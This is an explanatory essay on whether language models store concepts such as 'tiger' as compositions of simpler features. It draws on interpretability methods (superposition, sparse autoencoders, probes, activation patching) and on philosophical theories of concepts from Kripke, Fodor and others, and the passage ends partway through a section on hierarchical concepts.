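# How transformer weights encode derived concepts as compositions of simpler ones

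## What the proposal says and which parts of a transformer it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Almost all such models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a transformer until it predicts well, and any concept of tigers the model has is stored somewhere in those numbers rather than written in by hand. A "concept" here is anything a model treats as one kind of thing or property across many inputs. For example, a zoo leaflet, a line of Blake and a sentence in Portuguese can all involve the concept of tigers.

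How a trained model stores a concept such as "tiger" is an open question. One proposal is that models build many of their concepts from simpler ones, instead of storing a separate, unrelated entry for each. "Tiger" might consist of "large", "striped" and "cat", and the way to combine them would be encoded across the network's attention matrices, its feed-forward layers and the links between layers. "Tiger" would then be a derived concept, and its ingredients would be primitive, at least at that level of description.

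Four animals are enough to show the difference. The numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

| | large | striped | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tabby | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| zebra | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the table, "tiger" matches each of the other animals on two of the three properties, and anything the model learns about cats, such as that they eat meat, can apply to tiger, lion and tabby at once. If each animal instead had its own column with a single 1 in it, the code for "tiger" would have no more in common with "lion" than with "invoice". All three columns are necessary. Without "cat" the tiger would have the same code as the zebra, without "large" the same as the tabby, and without "striped" the same as the lion. The table also needs only three columns instead of four, and the difference grows quickly, since three yes-or-no columns can distinguish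 up to eight animals and twenty can distinguish about a million. The table is a crude account of tigers. It leaves out the orange coat, and it treats "cat" as primitive when "cat" could be broken down further.

### Four claims

The proposal combines four ideas, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. The representation claim: the list of numbers that stands for "tiger" inside the model is a combination of simpler features, where a feature is a variable the model represents and uses.
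2. The storage claim: the recipe sits in the weights, the numbers that training fixes, and the model has no separate entry for tigers.
3. The distribution claim: the recipe extends over several weight matrices and several layers.
4. The use claim: the model computes with the parts. When a text turns to the tiger's coat, for instance, the "striped" part affects the prediction, and later layers do not simply respond to "tiger" as a whole.

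Without further conditions, the representation claim is trivially true, because any list of numbers can be written as a sum of other lists in infinitely many ways. The claim is informative only if the sum is short and the same ingredients appear in other concepts with the same meaning. Even then, the use claim may be false, because every later layer might respond only to the total.

The storage claim needs a charitable reading, because every transformer has a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If "tiger" is in that vocabulary, it has its own entry. That entry could be an arbitrary label that later layers look up, or it could combine the same "striped" and "cat" components that occur in the vectors for other animals and that the rest of the weights act on. Shared components would be enough for the storage claim but not for the distribution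 claim, since the whole combination might be stored in that one table.

### Composition stored for a word and composition done in context

When a model reads the phrase "large striped cat", the text supplies the parts and the model has to combine them as it processes the phrase. The spelling of "tiger" doesn't indicate any of these parts, so if the model composes "tiger" from them, training must already have stored the composition.

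Models are good at the phrase problem. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a reverse dictionary, in which the model receives a description and has to produce the word. The tests mainly used Llama 3 70B and descriptions from a database of everyday objects. The model gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5% with 24. A control experiment tested whether it was merely matching descriptions to labels. The researchers included the description they were about to test in the prompt, but with a wrong label, such as a random string. When that was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it shifted to the proper word. Scrambling the word order of the description also affected its predictions, and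 66 other models showed broadly similar trends.

This is good evidence for composition in context, but it settles little about how the weights encode "tiger". A model that stored "tiger" as a single entry, with no record of the simpler concepts that make it up, could still learn to map "large striped cat" to that entry. The sensitivity to word order points to another difficulty with phrases, since "a large cat with stripes" and "a cat with large stripes" combine the same concepts but mean different things. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) examines whether a model's representations have any structure beyond such a "bag of features".

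### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A running model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are fixed once training ends and are the same for every input. The model computes activations as it processes each input, so it applies the same weights to "tiger" in a children's story and in a customs report but produces different activations. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that activations reveal a model's features, but the weights encode them by making parts of the network tend to activate on certain inputs.

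The storage and distribution claims concern weights, but most of the available methods examine activations. A common approach fits simple functions that map one layer's activations to the next layer's. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that these functions have a different mathematical form from the network's own, which makes it hard to trace them back to the weights that perform the computation.

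A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and takes a starting vector for each from the table mentioned above, the embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result to it. By the last layer, the vector at a position is

x = embedding + (sum of all attention outputs) + (sum of all feed-forward outputs),

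and a final matrix turns x into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. Because the stream is a plain sum, one can multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a much later one and obtain the direct connection between the two. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, and they are what "links between layers" amounts to in the proposal.

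Attention heads, of which each attention layer has several, carry information from one token position to another. To the stream at position i, a head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ,

where j runs over the positions up to and including i. The number Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. A matrix built from the head's query and key weights, the QK matrix, determines these shares, and the OV matrix W_OV, built from its output and value weights, determines what the head copies across. In "large striped cat", heads are the only route by which "large" and "striped" can reach the position of "cat". The heads in a layer work independently and their results add up. Each handles a fairly small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

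The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) works on one position at a time, through units called neurons. A simple neuron computes

a = σ(r · x + b)

and adds a · w to the stream. Here r is the direction the neuron reads, b is an offset, w is the direction it writes, and σ is a non-linear function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. The write direction never changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as one fixed vector that the context turns up or down. Many recent models use a gated version, the kind that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, analyse, in which the activation is a product of two readings. Neurons are plentiful. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and feed-forward layers hold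 more than two thirds of a model's weights by Beckmann and Queloz's reckoning.

Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised case in which these parts work together. A head brings "Golden Gate" to the position of the token "Bridge". A neuron that activates only when both inputs are present then writes a vector that adds "in San Francisco". This case has features of both stored and in-context composition. The text supplies the parts separately, as it does for "large striped cat", but together they refer to a particular bridge that the model learned facts about in training. The same is true of some single words, which the tokenizer splits into fragments that the model has to combine every time.

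### Features as directions, and superposition

The word "feature" has carried a good deal of weight so far, and it resists definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered three working definitions because they were not confident in any single one. The usual picture is more definite than the word. It assigns each feature f a direction d_f in the space of activations, so that a vector x in the stream is

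x = Σ v_f d_f,

with v_f for the value of the feature on this input. In the four-animal example, "tiger" would be the "large", "striped" and "cat" directions added together, and "lion" would be the same sum without "striped". Only the step from feature values to activations is linear in this picture. Working out from a page of text that a striped animal is involved may take any amount of non-linear computation.

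The values also aren't limited to ones and zeros, as they are in the table. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, a larger value may well mean more of that property. For an entity, Beckmann and Queloz suggest instead reading the value as how strongly the text evokes that entity. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) argues that some features don't fit on a line and need a space of two or more dimensions.

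A model has far more features to represent than its residual stream has dimensions. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the model could represent only as many features as it has dimensions. In superposition, the model exceeds this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap, the other features introduce error when the model reads any one of them, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off in small artificial networks. They had a network compress 20 features into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features active less often, it began to store additional ones along overlapping directions.

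Superposition works well for features that seldom occur together, but the parts of a composed concept have to occur together. Suppose a model had only two dimensions for "large", "striped" and "cat", and spaced the three directions 120 degrees apart. With "large" active alone, the readings are 1 for "large" and −0.5 for each of the others, and a neuron that sets negative numbers to zero removes the error. With all three active, as a tiger requires, the vectors cancel and the sum is zero, the same as when none is active.

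Real models have many more dimensions, so the cancellation would be far milder. By the Welch bound, a standard result on packing vectors, any 100,000 vectors in 100 dimensions must include at least one pair that is at least about six degrees away from perpendicular. This rules out an estimate, repeated by Beckmann and Queloz, that 100 dimensions easily hold 100,000 vectors at 88 to 92 degrees from one another. For the same number of vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the bound drops to about half a degree, which a model could tolerate much more easily.

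Researchers now dispute whether superposition explains what people see in real networks. The idea was first proposed because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal research essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread that evidence. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these sides have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. These audits are preliminary, and the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) instead assume that superposition is the main obstacle to reading a network's weights, because two features that never occur together can still have a large virtual weight between them that does nothing useful.

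The two positions partly concern different parts of the transformer. Cammarata's count concerns neurons, and even perfectly clean neurons would have to pass information through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. So the proposal about tigers can hold whether or not most neurons are clean. If most are, its recipes should be easier to find, perhaps by reading the neurons directly.

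### How researchers look for features and test them

The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z's at zero.

The list has more entries than there are dimensions, to allow for superposition, and a penalty during training keeps the sums short. Each entry is called a latent, and some latents look like whole concepts. Beckmann and Queloz describe one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers set it to ten times its usual maximum, the model output the claim that it was the bridge. Such a latent looks more like a separate entry for the concept than a composition of simpler ones. But an SAE fits short sums to any activations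 it is given, so its list may not match the features the model uses, and Beckmann and Queloz note that the method's reliability is still debated.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict whether a property is present, such as whether the animal in the text has stripes. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A probe can therefore support the representation claim but not the use claim.

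Activation patching can test whether a model's answer depends on particular activations, because it changes them. The researcher saves some activations from a run on one text and substitutes them for the corresponding activations in a run on another. In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, for example, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) save the activations for "Bagel" from a sentence that describes one, insert them at the position of "cherry" in "The color of a cherry is", and measure how much the score for "brown" rises. A large rise means that the patched activations carry information about bagels that the answer depends on.

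Almeida and colleagues did this in six models of between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. In 61–78% of layer comparisons, the narrower concept had its effect in earlier layers than the broader one above it. This is some evidence against the idea that a model finishes "cat" before adding stripes, but patching a noun only shows where its vector influences an answer, and its parts may have been combined elsewhere. The results for single attention heads varied so much that the researchers inferred that concepts are spread across heads. This is weak evidence, because noise would also produce variation.

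Switching components off gives somewhat firmer support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to that fact. They studied facts, such as who wrote the fourth Gospel, so their findings may or may not apply to how a model composes a concept like "tiger" from simpler ones.

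All of these methods can produce results where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the then-standard analysis found apparent brain responses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes similar results for neural networks, where probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A decomposition of "tiger" is therefore weak evidence until someone has shown that the same method doesn't produce one from an untrained model.

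Parameter decomposition analyses the weights directly. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model, with 67 million weights, into many simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Together with a small remainder, the pieces add up to the original matrix. Training favours decompositions in which only a few pieces matter on any given input, and tests this by removing the supposedly idle pieces in whatever combination damages the output most. Some of the pieces in the attention layers span several heads. This is more direct evidence for the distribution claim than patching gives, because it comes from the weights. However, it shows only that a computation can extend across heads within a layer, in a model far smaller than those people use.

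## What makes a concept primitive or derived

The idea that people build concepts such as "tiger" out of simpler ones is far older than language models. For most of its history, people pursued it by looking for definitions. On the classical theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* presents it, every complex concept can be analyzed into conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under it. The usual example is "bachelor", since all bachelors are unmarried men and any unmarried man is a bachelor. "Unmarried" may have a definition too, but the definitions have to stop somewhere, and the concepts where they stop are primitive.

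According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), part of the theory's appeal is that it uses the same parts to explain learning, recognition and reference. A child would learn "tiger" by putting "large", "striped" and "cat" together, and would recognise a tiger by checking for all three. The word would apply to exactly the things that have all three features.

Few definitions survive scrutiny. Philosophers traditionally took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier challenged this in 1963, and dozens of papers later they still haven't agreed on a replacement. The definitions may exist and just be hard to state, but there is an argument that no list of familiar properties could define "tiger".

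### Kripke on the dictionary's tiger

In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke examined a definition of "tiger" based on the Shorter Oxford English Dictionary: a "large carnivorous quadrupedal feline", tawny yellow with blackish stripes and a white belly. He took the example from another philosopher, Paul Ziff, who had already objected to the "quadrupedal" condition. Someone who says "look, a three-legged tiger" may be wrong but isn't contradicting themselves, as they would be if having four legs were part of what "tiger" means.

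Kripke also argues that tigers need not have four legs even normally, so the condition can't be rescued by allowing for accidents. Suppose an optical illusion deceived the explorers who first described tigers, and the whole species has three legs. Kripke thinks we would conclude that tigers have three legs, not that there are no tigers. He extends the reasoning to colour and diet, and it works equally well for stripes, so none of these conditions is necessary.

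Kripke argues that they aren't sufficient either. If travellers found animals that looked exactly like tigers but turned out to be reptiles, we would deny that these were tigers. Because a reptile isn't a feline, Kripke leaves out the word "feline" or reads it as "looks like a cat". His reason is that people had to discover which biological family tigers belong to.

A looser theory would require a tiger to have only most of the listed properties. Kripke rejects this too, because the reptiles have all the visible properties and real tigers might turn out to have none of them. In his view, "tiger" works much like a proper name. People first identified the species by its appearance, but the word refers to the species, whatever its members turn out to look like.

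These arguments depend on intuitions about what people would say in strange circumstances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research that casts doubt on whether everyone shares Kripke's similar intuitions about proper names. Even if he is right, his conclusion is about what "tiger" refers to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates a concept, which refers to things in the world, from the information a person stores with it and uses to recognise and think about those things. The stored information doesn't settle the reference in any simple way. Someone can therefore store "striped" with "tiger" and use it to recognise tigers, even though the word also applies to tigers without stripes.

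### Fodor's atoms and the pet fish

Psychologists had a different reason to move away from definitions. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them as fruit more quickly, which a definition of "fruit" doesn't explain. Prototype theory explains it by basing membership in a category on having enough of the properties that members typically have. But typicality alone doesn't refute definitions. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, points out that people find some even numbers more typical than others, although "even number" has a good definition.

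The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that prototypes fail too, and that the concepts behind single words have no parts at all. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, give the core of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Concepts must combine, so that the content of "brown cow" comes from the contents of "brown" and "cow".
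2. Definitions would combine in this way, but hardly any words have them.
3. Prototypes exist and people share them, but they don't combine.
4. So neither definitions nor prototypes can be what concepts are, and it is reasonable to suppose that the concepts behind single words are atoms.

Fodor accepted that "brown cow" has parts. He would have agreed that people compose "large striped cat" from three concepts, but would have denied that "tiger" contains any of them. He was therefore arguing against stored composition, which the proposal about language models requires.

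Fodor supported the second premise by citing the poor record of attempts at definition and the lack of evidence that children learn a concept's supposed parts first. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, recounts a further objection, which Fodor called the residuum problem. If "red" consisted of "coloured" and something else, the remainder should be a possible concept by itself. But whatever picks out the red things already picks out coloured things, so "coloured" adds nothing. The objection is weaker for "tiger", since removing "cat" leaves "large" and "striped", which also fit a zebra. "Striped" is more vulnerable to it, because it's hard to say what to add to "patterned" to get "striped".

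The third premise rests on an example from the psychologists Osherson and Smith. A goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish, but it has little in common with typical pets, such as dogs, or typical fish, such as cod. If the prototype of "pet fish" were a simple combination of the prototypes of "pet" and "fish", we would expect it to be something between a dog and a cod.

Hampton replies that prototypes do combine, though not by the rules of logic. In one experiment, 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They accepted as both 54% of the sports that they had said were not games, and 25% of the games that they had said were not sports. They rejected only 11% of the activities that they had put in both categories.

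Pooling the features of the two concepts predicts this pattern. Suppose "sport" and "game" each have three typical features, and an activity needs two of the three to qualify. The pooled list has six features, so four should be enough for the combination. An activity with all three sport features and one game feature then qualifies as a sport that is a game, even though it doesn't qualify as a game. Hampton also describes a study by Jönsson in which everyone who watched a video agreed that a man was smoking, and 39% agreed that he was walking. 70% agreed that he was "smoking and walking", almost exactly the average of the other two figures.

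But pooling doesn't explain all the features of a combined concept. When people listed the features of pets that are birds, they left out "cuddly" and "flies south in winter" and added "lives in cages" and "talks", neither of which was a feature of pets or of birds in general. Hampton accepts, as a consequence, that the meaning of a phrase doesn't always follow from its parts and their arrangement. He therefore rejects the strict form of Fodor's first premise, and their disagreement is mainly about how strictly concepts have to combine.

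Laurence and Margolis answer Fodor without giving up that premise. They find two unstated assumptions in his argument. One is that a combined concept must have the same kind of structure as its parts. Fodor's own theory contradicts this assumption. It explains what "dog" refers to by a causal link between dogs and the concept, but explains what "dog owner" refers to by combining what its parts refer to. A prototype theorist could likewise let "pet fish" refer to whatever is both a pet and a fish.

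The other assumption, that a prototype must be the whole of a concept, may be false. The prototype might be only the part that people use for quick recognition, while a separate core determines what the concept refers to and combines with other concepts. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) develops this idea into a model in which atomic concepts are linked to several kinds of structure. A language model would be organised the same way if its entry for "tiger" were only a label that later layers used to look up properties such as stripes. It would encode that tigers have stripes without composing "tiger" from simpler concepts, so finding "striped" with a probe in its later layers would not show whether "tiger" was composed or looked up.

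A third reply redefines concepts as vectors. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, argue that human concepts are points in a space of perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. A point's meaning depends on its relations to other points and on how mental processes use it. Distance can account for typicality, since the vector for "robin" can lie closer to "bird" than the vector for "penguin" does. On this view, people produce definitions when they use the vectors to generate language, so a shortage of good definitions doesn't count against the theory. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that no model they reviewed captures everything people do with concepts.

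Vectors don't solve the pet fish problem by themselves. If neither "pet" nor "bird" has a component for cages, their sum won't have one either. Some further computation must add it, which networks can do because they aren't limited to addition. Vectors also don't settle Fodor's question, because an arbitrary label for "tiger" would be a vector too, and Fodor could say that his atoms are vectors.

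### Three readings of "large striped cat"

Saying that "tiger" consists of "large", "striped" and "cat" can mean that these parts define the concept, that they are typical of tigers, or only that some mind or model stores the concept as those parts. Three difficult examples, all animals, help to distinguish these readings.

The first is an albino tiger without visible stripes. If the parts define a tiger, this animal isn't one, which is wrong. If the parts are only typical of tigers, two out of three might be enough, but then the lion, the tabby and the zebra also count as tigers, because each has two. The typicality reading therefore needs more parts, such as body shape, habitat and parentage.

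A stuffed tiger in a museum is large and striped, but people may hesitate over whether it is a cat, and they will hesitate just as much over whether it is a tiger. Defining a tiger as a large, striped cat therefore replaces one uncertain question with another. A toy raises a similar question. Grindrod suggests that in "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the vector for "lion" could lose "ferocious" and gain "cuddly" as it passes through the model's layers. That would be an adjustment in context to whatever the model had stored.

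Defining a tiger as a large striped cat is a problem because the standard for "large" depends on what is being described. As Hampton observes, a large ant is smaller than a small elephant. If "large" means large for its kind, a very large tabby fits the definition of a tiger. An absolute standard of size would exclude that tabby, but if someone bred a 200-kilogram tabby, it would fit the definition too. By Kripke's reasoning, that animal would still be a tabby.

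The storage reading is about what the model stores, so none of these animals counts against it. A model can store "striped" as part of "tiger" and cancel it when the word "albino" comes first. It can also store parts that are false of tigers. If enough adventure stories put tigers in Africa, an "Africa" component might help the model predict the next word. The proposal about language models needs only the storage reading, so it can be true even if Kripke is right about the meaning of the word. Evidence for the proposal has to come from the model's weights and activations, not from a convincing dictionary entry.

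### Four meanings of "primitive" in a network

If the parts are a matter of storage, which of them are primitive also depends on the network, and the word can have at least four meanings there:

1. The feature cannot be split further. Its direction is not a sum of other features that the model uses.
2. It varies independently, so it can change while the other features stay as they are.
3. The model's circuits read it directly. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a computation together, and at least one of them takes this feature as its input, as opposed to a mixture that contains it.
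4. It belongs to the shortest description. Anyone who wanted to record the model's activations as briefly as possible would put it on the list of ingredients.

A concept can be primitive in one of these senses and derived in another, even in a tiny model. Suppose that "large", "striped" and "cat" have perpendicular unit vectors, and that each animal's vector is the sum given in the table. "Striped" is then primitive in the first two senses. "Tiger" is primitive in neither, because its vector is the sum of the other three and it can't be turned on or off without changing at least one of them.

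Suppose that only one neuron uses these directions. It adds the three readings, subtracts 2, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The output is 1 for the tiger and 0 for the lion, the tabby and the zebra. The neuron reads the direction of "tiger" as a whole. It doesn't respond to stripes as such, since a lion with "large" at double strength would also give 1. So in the third sense, "tiger" is primitive in this model and "striped" isn't.

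The fourth sense depends on how often tigers are mentioned. Each mention uses all three ingredients on the list, or just one if "tiger" is added as a fourth, so adding it saves 2n uses over n mentions. If each added ingredient counts as much as 1,000 uses, including "tiger" lowers the total once there are more than 500 mentions. "Tiger" would therefore be primitive in a collection of zoo newsletters and derived in a collection of tax rulings, even though the model's weights are the same.

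| Meaning of "primitive" | "striped" | "tiger" |
|---|---|---|
| cannot be split further | yes | no |
| varies independently | yes | no |
| read directly by a circuit | no | yes |
| in the shortest description | yes | only with more than 500 mentions |

A concept can also be primitive in one of the first two senses but not the other. If every cat in the training text has whiskers and nothing else does, "whiskered" may have an indivisible direction of its own even though it never varies independently of "cat".

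Some trained networks show something like the split between the second and third senses. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several of Fodor's requirements into tests for image models. They generated pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either clean or fuzzy outlines. They used simple classifiers to read these properties from the output of five image networks, then erased one property at a time. The other properties stayed readable, as independence requires.

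Lovering and Pavlick also tested whether the erased property mattered to classification. Without it, a classifier should have to guess between classes that differ in that property, but should otherwise do as well as before. The models failed this test. The erasure method may partly explain the failure, since it removed only the most prominent direction for each property, and they expect newer methods to give different results. They also chose the properties themselves, so the experiment couldn't show whether the networks had other primitives.

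### SAE features and the word "growing"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours something close to the fourth sense, because it is trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Grindrod asks whether these features could also be the parts of word meanings, as "unmarried" and "man" are supposed to be parts of "bachelor".

An SAE's ability to rebuild activations from its latents doesn't settle which concepts are primitive. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on a separate sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many strips would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild many words from them, but a strip shared by two words would carry no information about what they mean. Grindrod grants that the latents have an advantage over the strips, since people can often interpret them.

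Grindrod illustrates the latents with the word "growing" from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael describes himself as growing grim about the mouth. In a single-layer transformer, only four latents are noticeably active on this word. One responds to forms of "grow" and is at 45% of its maximum. The other three, at 8 to 15% of theirs, respond to words ending in "-ing", words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and verbs connected with the body. Grindrod chose this case because it is unusually tidy, and agrees that the four latents capture something of what "growing" does in the sentence. But explaining "growing" by "grow" hardly decomposes it, and the "grow" latent carries nearly all of the core meaning, which leaves little for the others to add.

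Grindrod then drew 25 latents at random from SAEs for five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their labels include roofing materials, air conditioning, sports injuries and pilot credentials. These are far more specific than one would expect of basic ingredients, and latents in larger SAEs tend to be even more specific. The largest SAE that Grindrod mentions has 34 million latents, many more than there are words to decompose. A large SAE also has room for separate "red circle" and "blue square" latents, which lets it represent each with fewer latents than if it combined a colour with a shape. Grindrod concludes that latents are units of meaning on a par with words, and that both get their meaning from their similarity to everything else in the space. This is a form of holism, the view that what a word means depends on its relations to other words.

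A defender of composition could reply that the preference for "red circle" comes from how researchers train SAEs, so it would appear even if the network kept colour and shape apart. The "tiger" calculation likewise gives a frequent combination its own entry whether or not its vector is a sum. The absence of basic ingredients from an SAE's list is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. The example doesn't address whether the "grow" latent would itself break down into smaller ones.

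The random sample is also very small. Five SAEs of this size have about 80,000 latents between them. If 500 of those were general ingredients such as "striped", a sample of 25 would include at least one only about one time in seven. Grindrod's sample is good evidence that most latents are specific, but it can't rule out a minority of general ones.

Grindrod also offers the defender some help. Traditional definitions treat each part as either present or absent, whereas latents contribute by degree, which may be why philosophers had so little success stating definitions. But it isn't clear what a king with half the usual amount of "royal" would be. This is a serious problem if "royal" is part of the meaning of "king", but much less serious if the amount only measures how strongly the model will tend to produce words like "throne".

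The "-ing" latent is a better example of composition than Grindrod's discussion suggests. Unlike a strip of paper, it responds to many verbs and marks the same thing in each. If lowering its activation made the model treat "growing" more like "grow", and had the corresponding effect on "walking" and "singing", the latent would be a reusable part that the model computes with. But it would be a part of the word's grammar, and "tiger" needs parts about the animal.

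## A concept as a sum of feature vectors

The simplest way to build "tiger" from parts about the animal is to add them together. The additive account treats a concept's vector as a sum of feature directions, like any other vector in the residual stream:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where each v is the vector of a feature and each a is the amount of that feature in the concept.

If "large", "striped" and "cat" have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the tiger's vector is (1, 1, 1), the lion's is (1, 0, 1), the tabby's is (0, 1, 1) and the zebra's is (1, 1, 0). A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the animal's vector with the feature's vector, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The dot product with "striped" is 1 for the tiger and 0 for the lion.

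The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The tiger and the lion have a dot product of 2 and lengths of √3 and √2, so their cosine is 2/√6, or about 0.82. The tiger has the same cosine with the tabby and with the zebra. Any two of the lion, the tabby and the zebra share only one property, so their cosine is 0.5.

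Feature vectors can also be subtracted. Tiger minus lion leaves (0, 1, 0), the vector for "striped", and adding that to horse, (1, 0, 0), gives zebra. The best-known example with real word vectors is king − man + woman, which is close to "queen".

### The albino tiger

An albino tiger without visible stripes has the vector (1, 0, 1), and so does the lion. A layer that receives only these three numbers can't distinguish the two animals.

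Adding more features would help if they distinguish tigers from lions. "White" separates the albino tiger from an ordinary lion but not from a white lion. Head shape or habitat might do better. The other remedy is to add an identity component, a feature that only tigers have. With this as a fourth entry, the ordinary tiger becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), the albino (1, 0, 1, 1) and the lion (1, 0, 1, 0). The albino is now closer to the ordinary tiger (cosine 0.87) than to the lion (0.82).

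The identity component is a small separate entry for tigers, which conflicts with the storage claim that there is no such entry. In this example it makes up a quarter of the tiger vector's squared length. In a real model, the vector could be any mixture, from almost entirely shared parts to almost entirely the identity component. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the vector the shared parts account for.

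A sum also has no order, so for a scene with several animals it doesn't record which of them has the stripes.

### Thorpe's four codes

A model can spread "tiger" over many neurons without composing it from simpler concepts. Olah (2023) makes this point in *Distributed Representations* with four codes for coloured shapes that Simon Thorpe devised in 1989 to illustrate ideas in neuroscience. In all four, each neuron is either on or off. Four colours and four shapes, for example, give 16 kinds of object.

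Thorpe's local code has one neuron for each of the 16 kinds of object. His semi-local code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in total, so a red circle turns on the "red" and "circle" neurons. The dense code gives each of the 16 objects an arbitrary pattern over four neurons, as four binary digits can number 16 items. The semi-distributed code represents colour and shape separately, but gives each colour a pattern over a few neurons that the colours share, and does the same for shapes. For example, neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square.

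Olah argues that the four codes differ in two separate respects, composition and superposition, so they don't fit on a single scale from local to distributed. The semi-local code uses composition, because it builds objects from reusable features. The dense code uses superposition without composition. Its features are whole objects, as in the local code, but it packs them into fewer neurons than there are objects. The semi-distributed code uses both composition and superposition. Only the semi-local and semi-distributed codes resemble the recipe for "tiger", although the dense code looks the most distributed.

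With the local code, a later neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. Composing features in the semi-local code makes this impossible. The vectors for black circle and white triangle have the same sum as those for black triangle and white circle, since each pair contains each of the four features once. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two pairs the same combined score, so the neuron can't score both members of one pair above a threshold and both members of the other below it.

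Olah also uses the local code to warn about probes. A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly on this code by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, even though the code has no "red" feature. Similarly, if a model had a separate neuron for every animal, a probe for "striped" could succeed by giving weight to the tiger, tabby and zebra neurons. Researchers can check for this by leaving some striped animals, such as the okapi, out of the probe's training data. A probe that had found a shared "striped" direction would still classify the okapi as striped, but one that had only learned weights for individual animals' neurons would not have learned to give the okapi's neuron any weight.

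Composition and superposition compete for space. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible patterns. A model can use these patterns to represent every combination of 10 features, or to represent 1,024 separate items that never combine, though reading the items back takes a non-linear step. It can't represent 1,024 features that combine freely. Olah generalizes this to m binary neurons, which can represent either m fully composable features or exponentially many separate items.

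Features compete less when only a few are active at once. Choosing three features out of 100 gives 161,700 combinations, and 18 binary neurons have enough patterns to represent each one. If any combination of the 100 features could be active, they would need 100 neurons. Elhage and colleagues found the same effect when they made features rarer in their small networks. However, having enough patterns doesn't guarantee that a later layer can read each feature without interference.

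### Categories within categories

The four-animal table treats "cat" as a property like "striped", but cats are a kind of mammal and mammals are a kind of animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived what the vectors for such a hierarchy should look like in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied only the model's last step, which scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the token's output vector with the final state of the residual stream.

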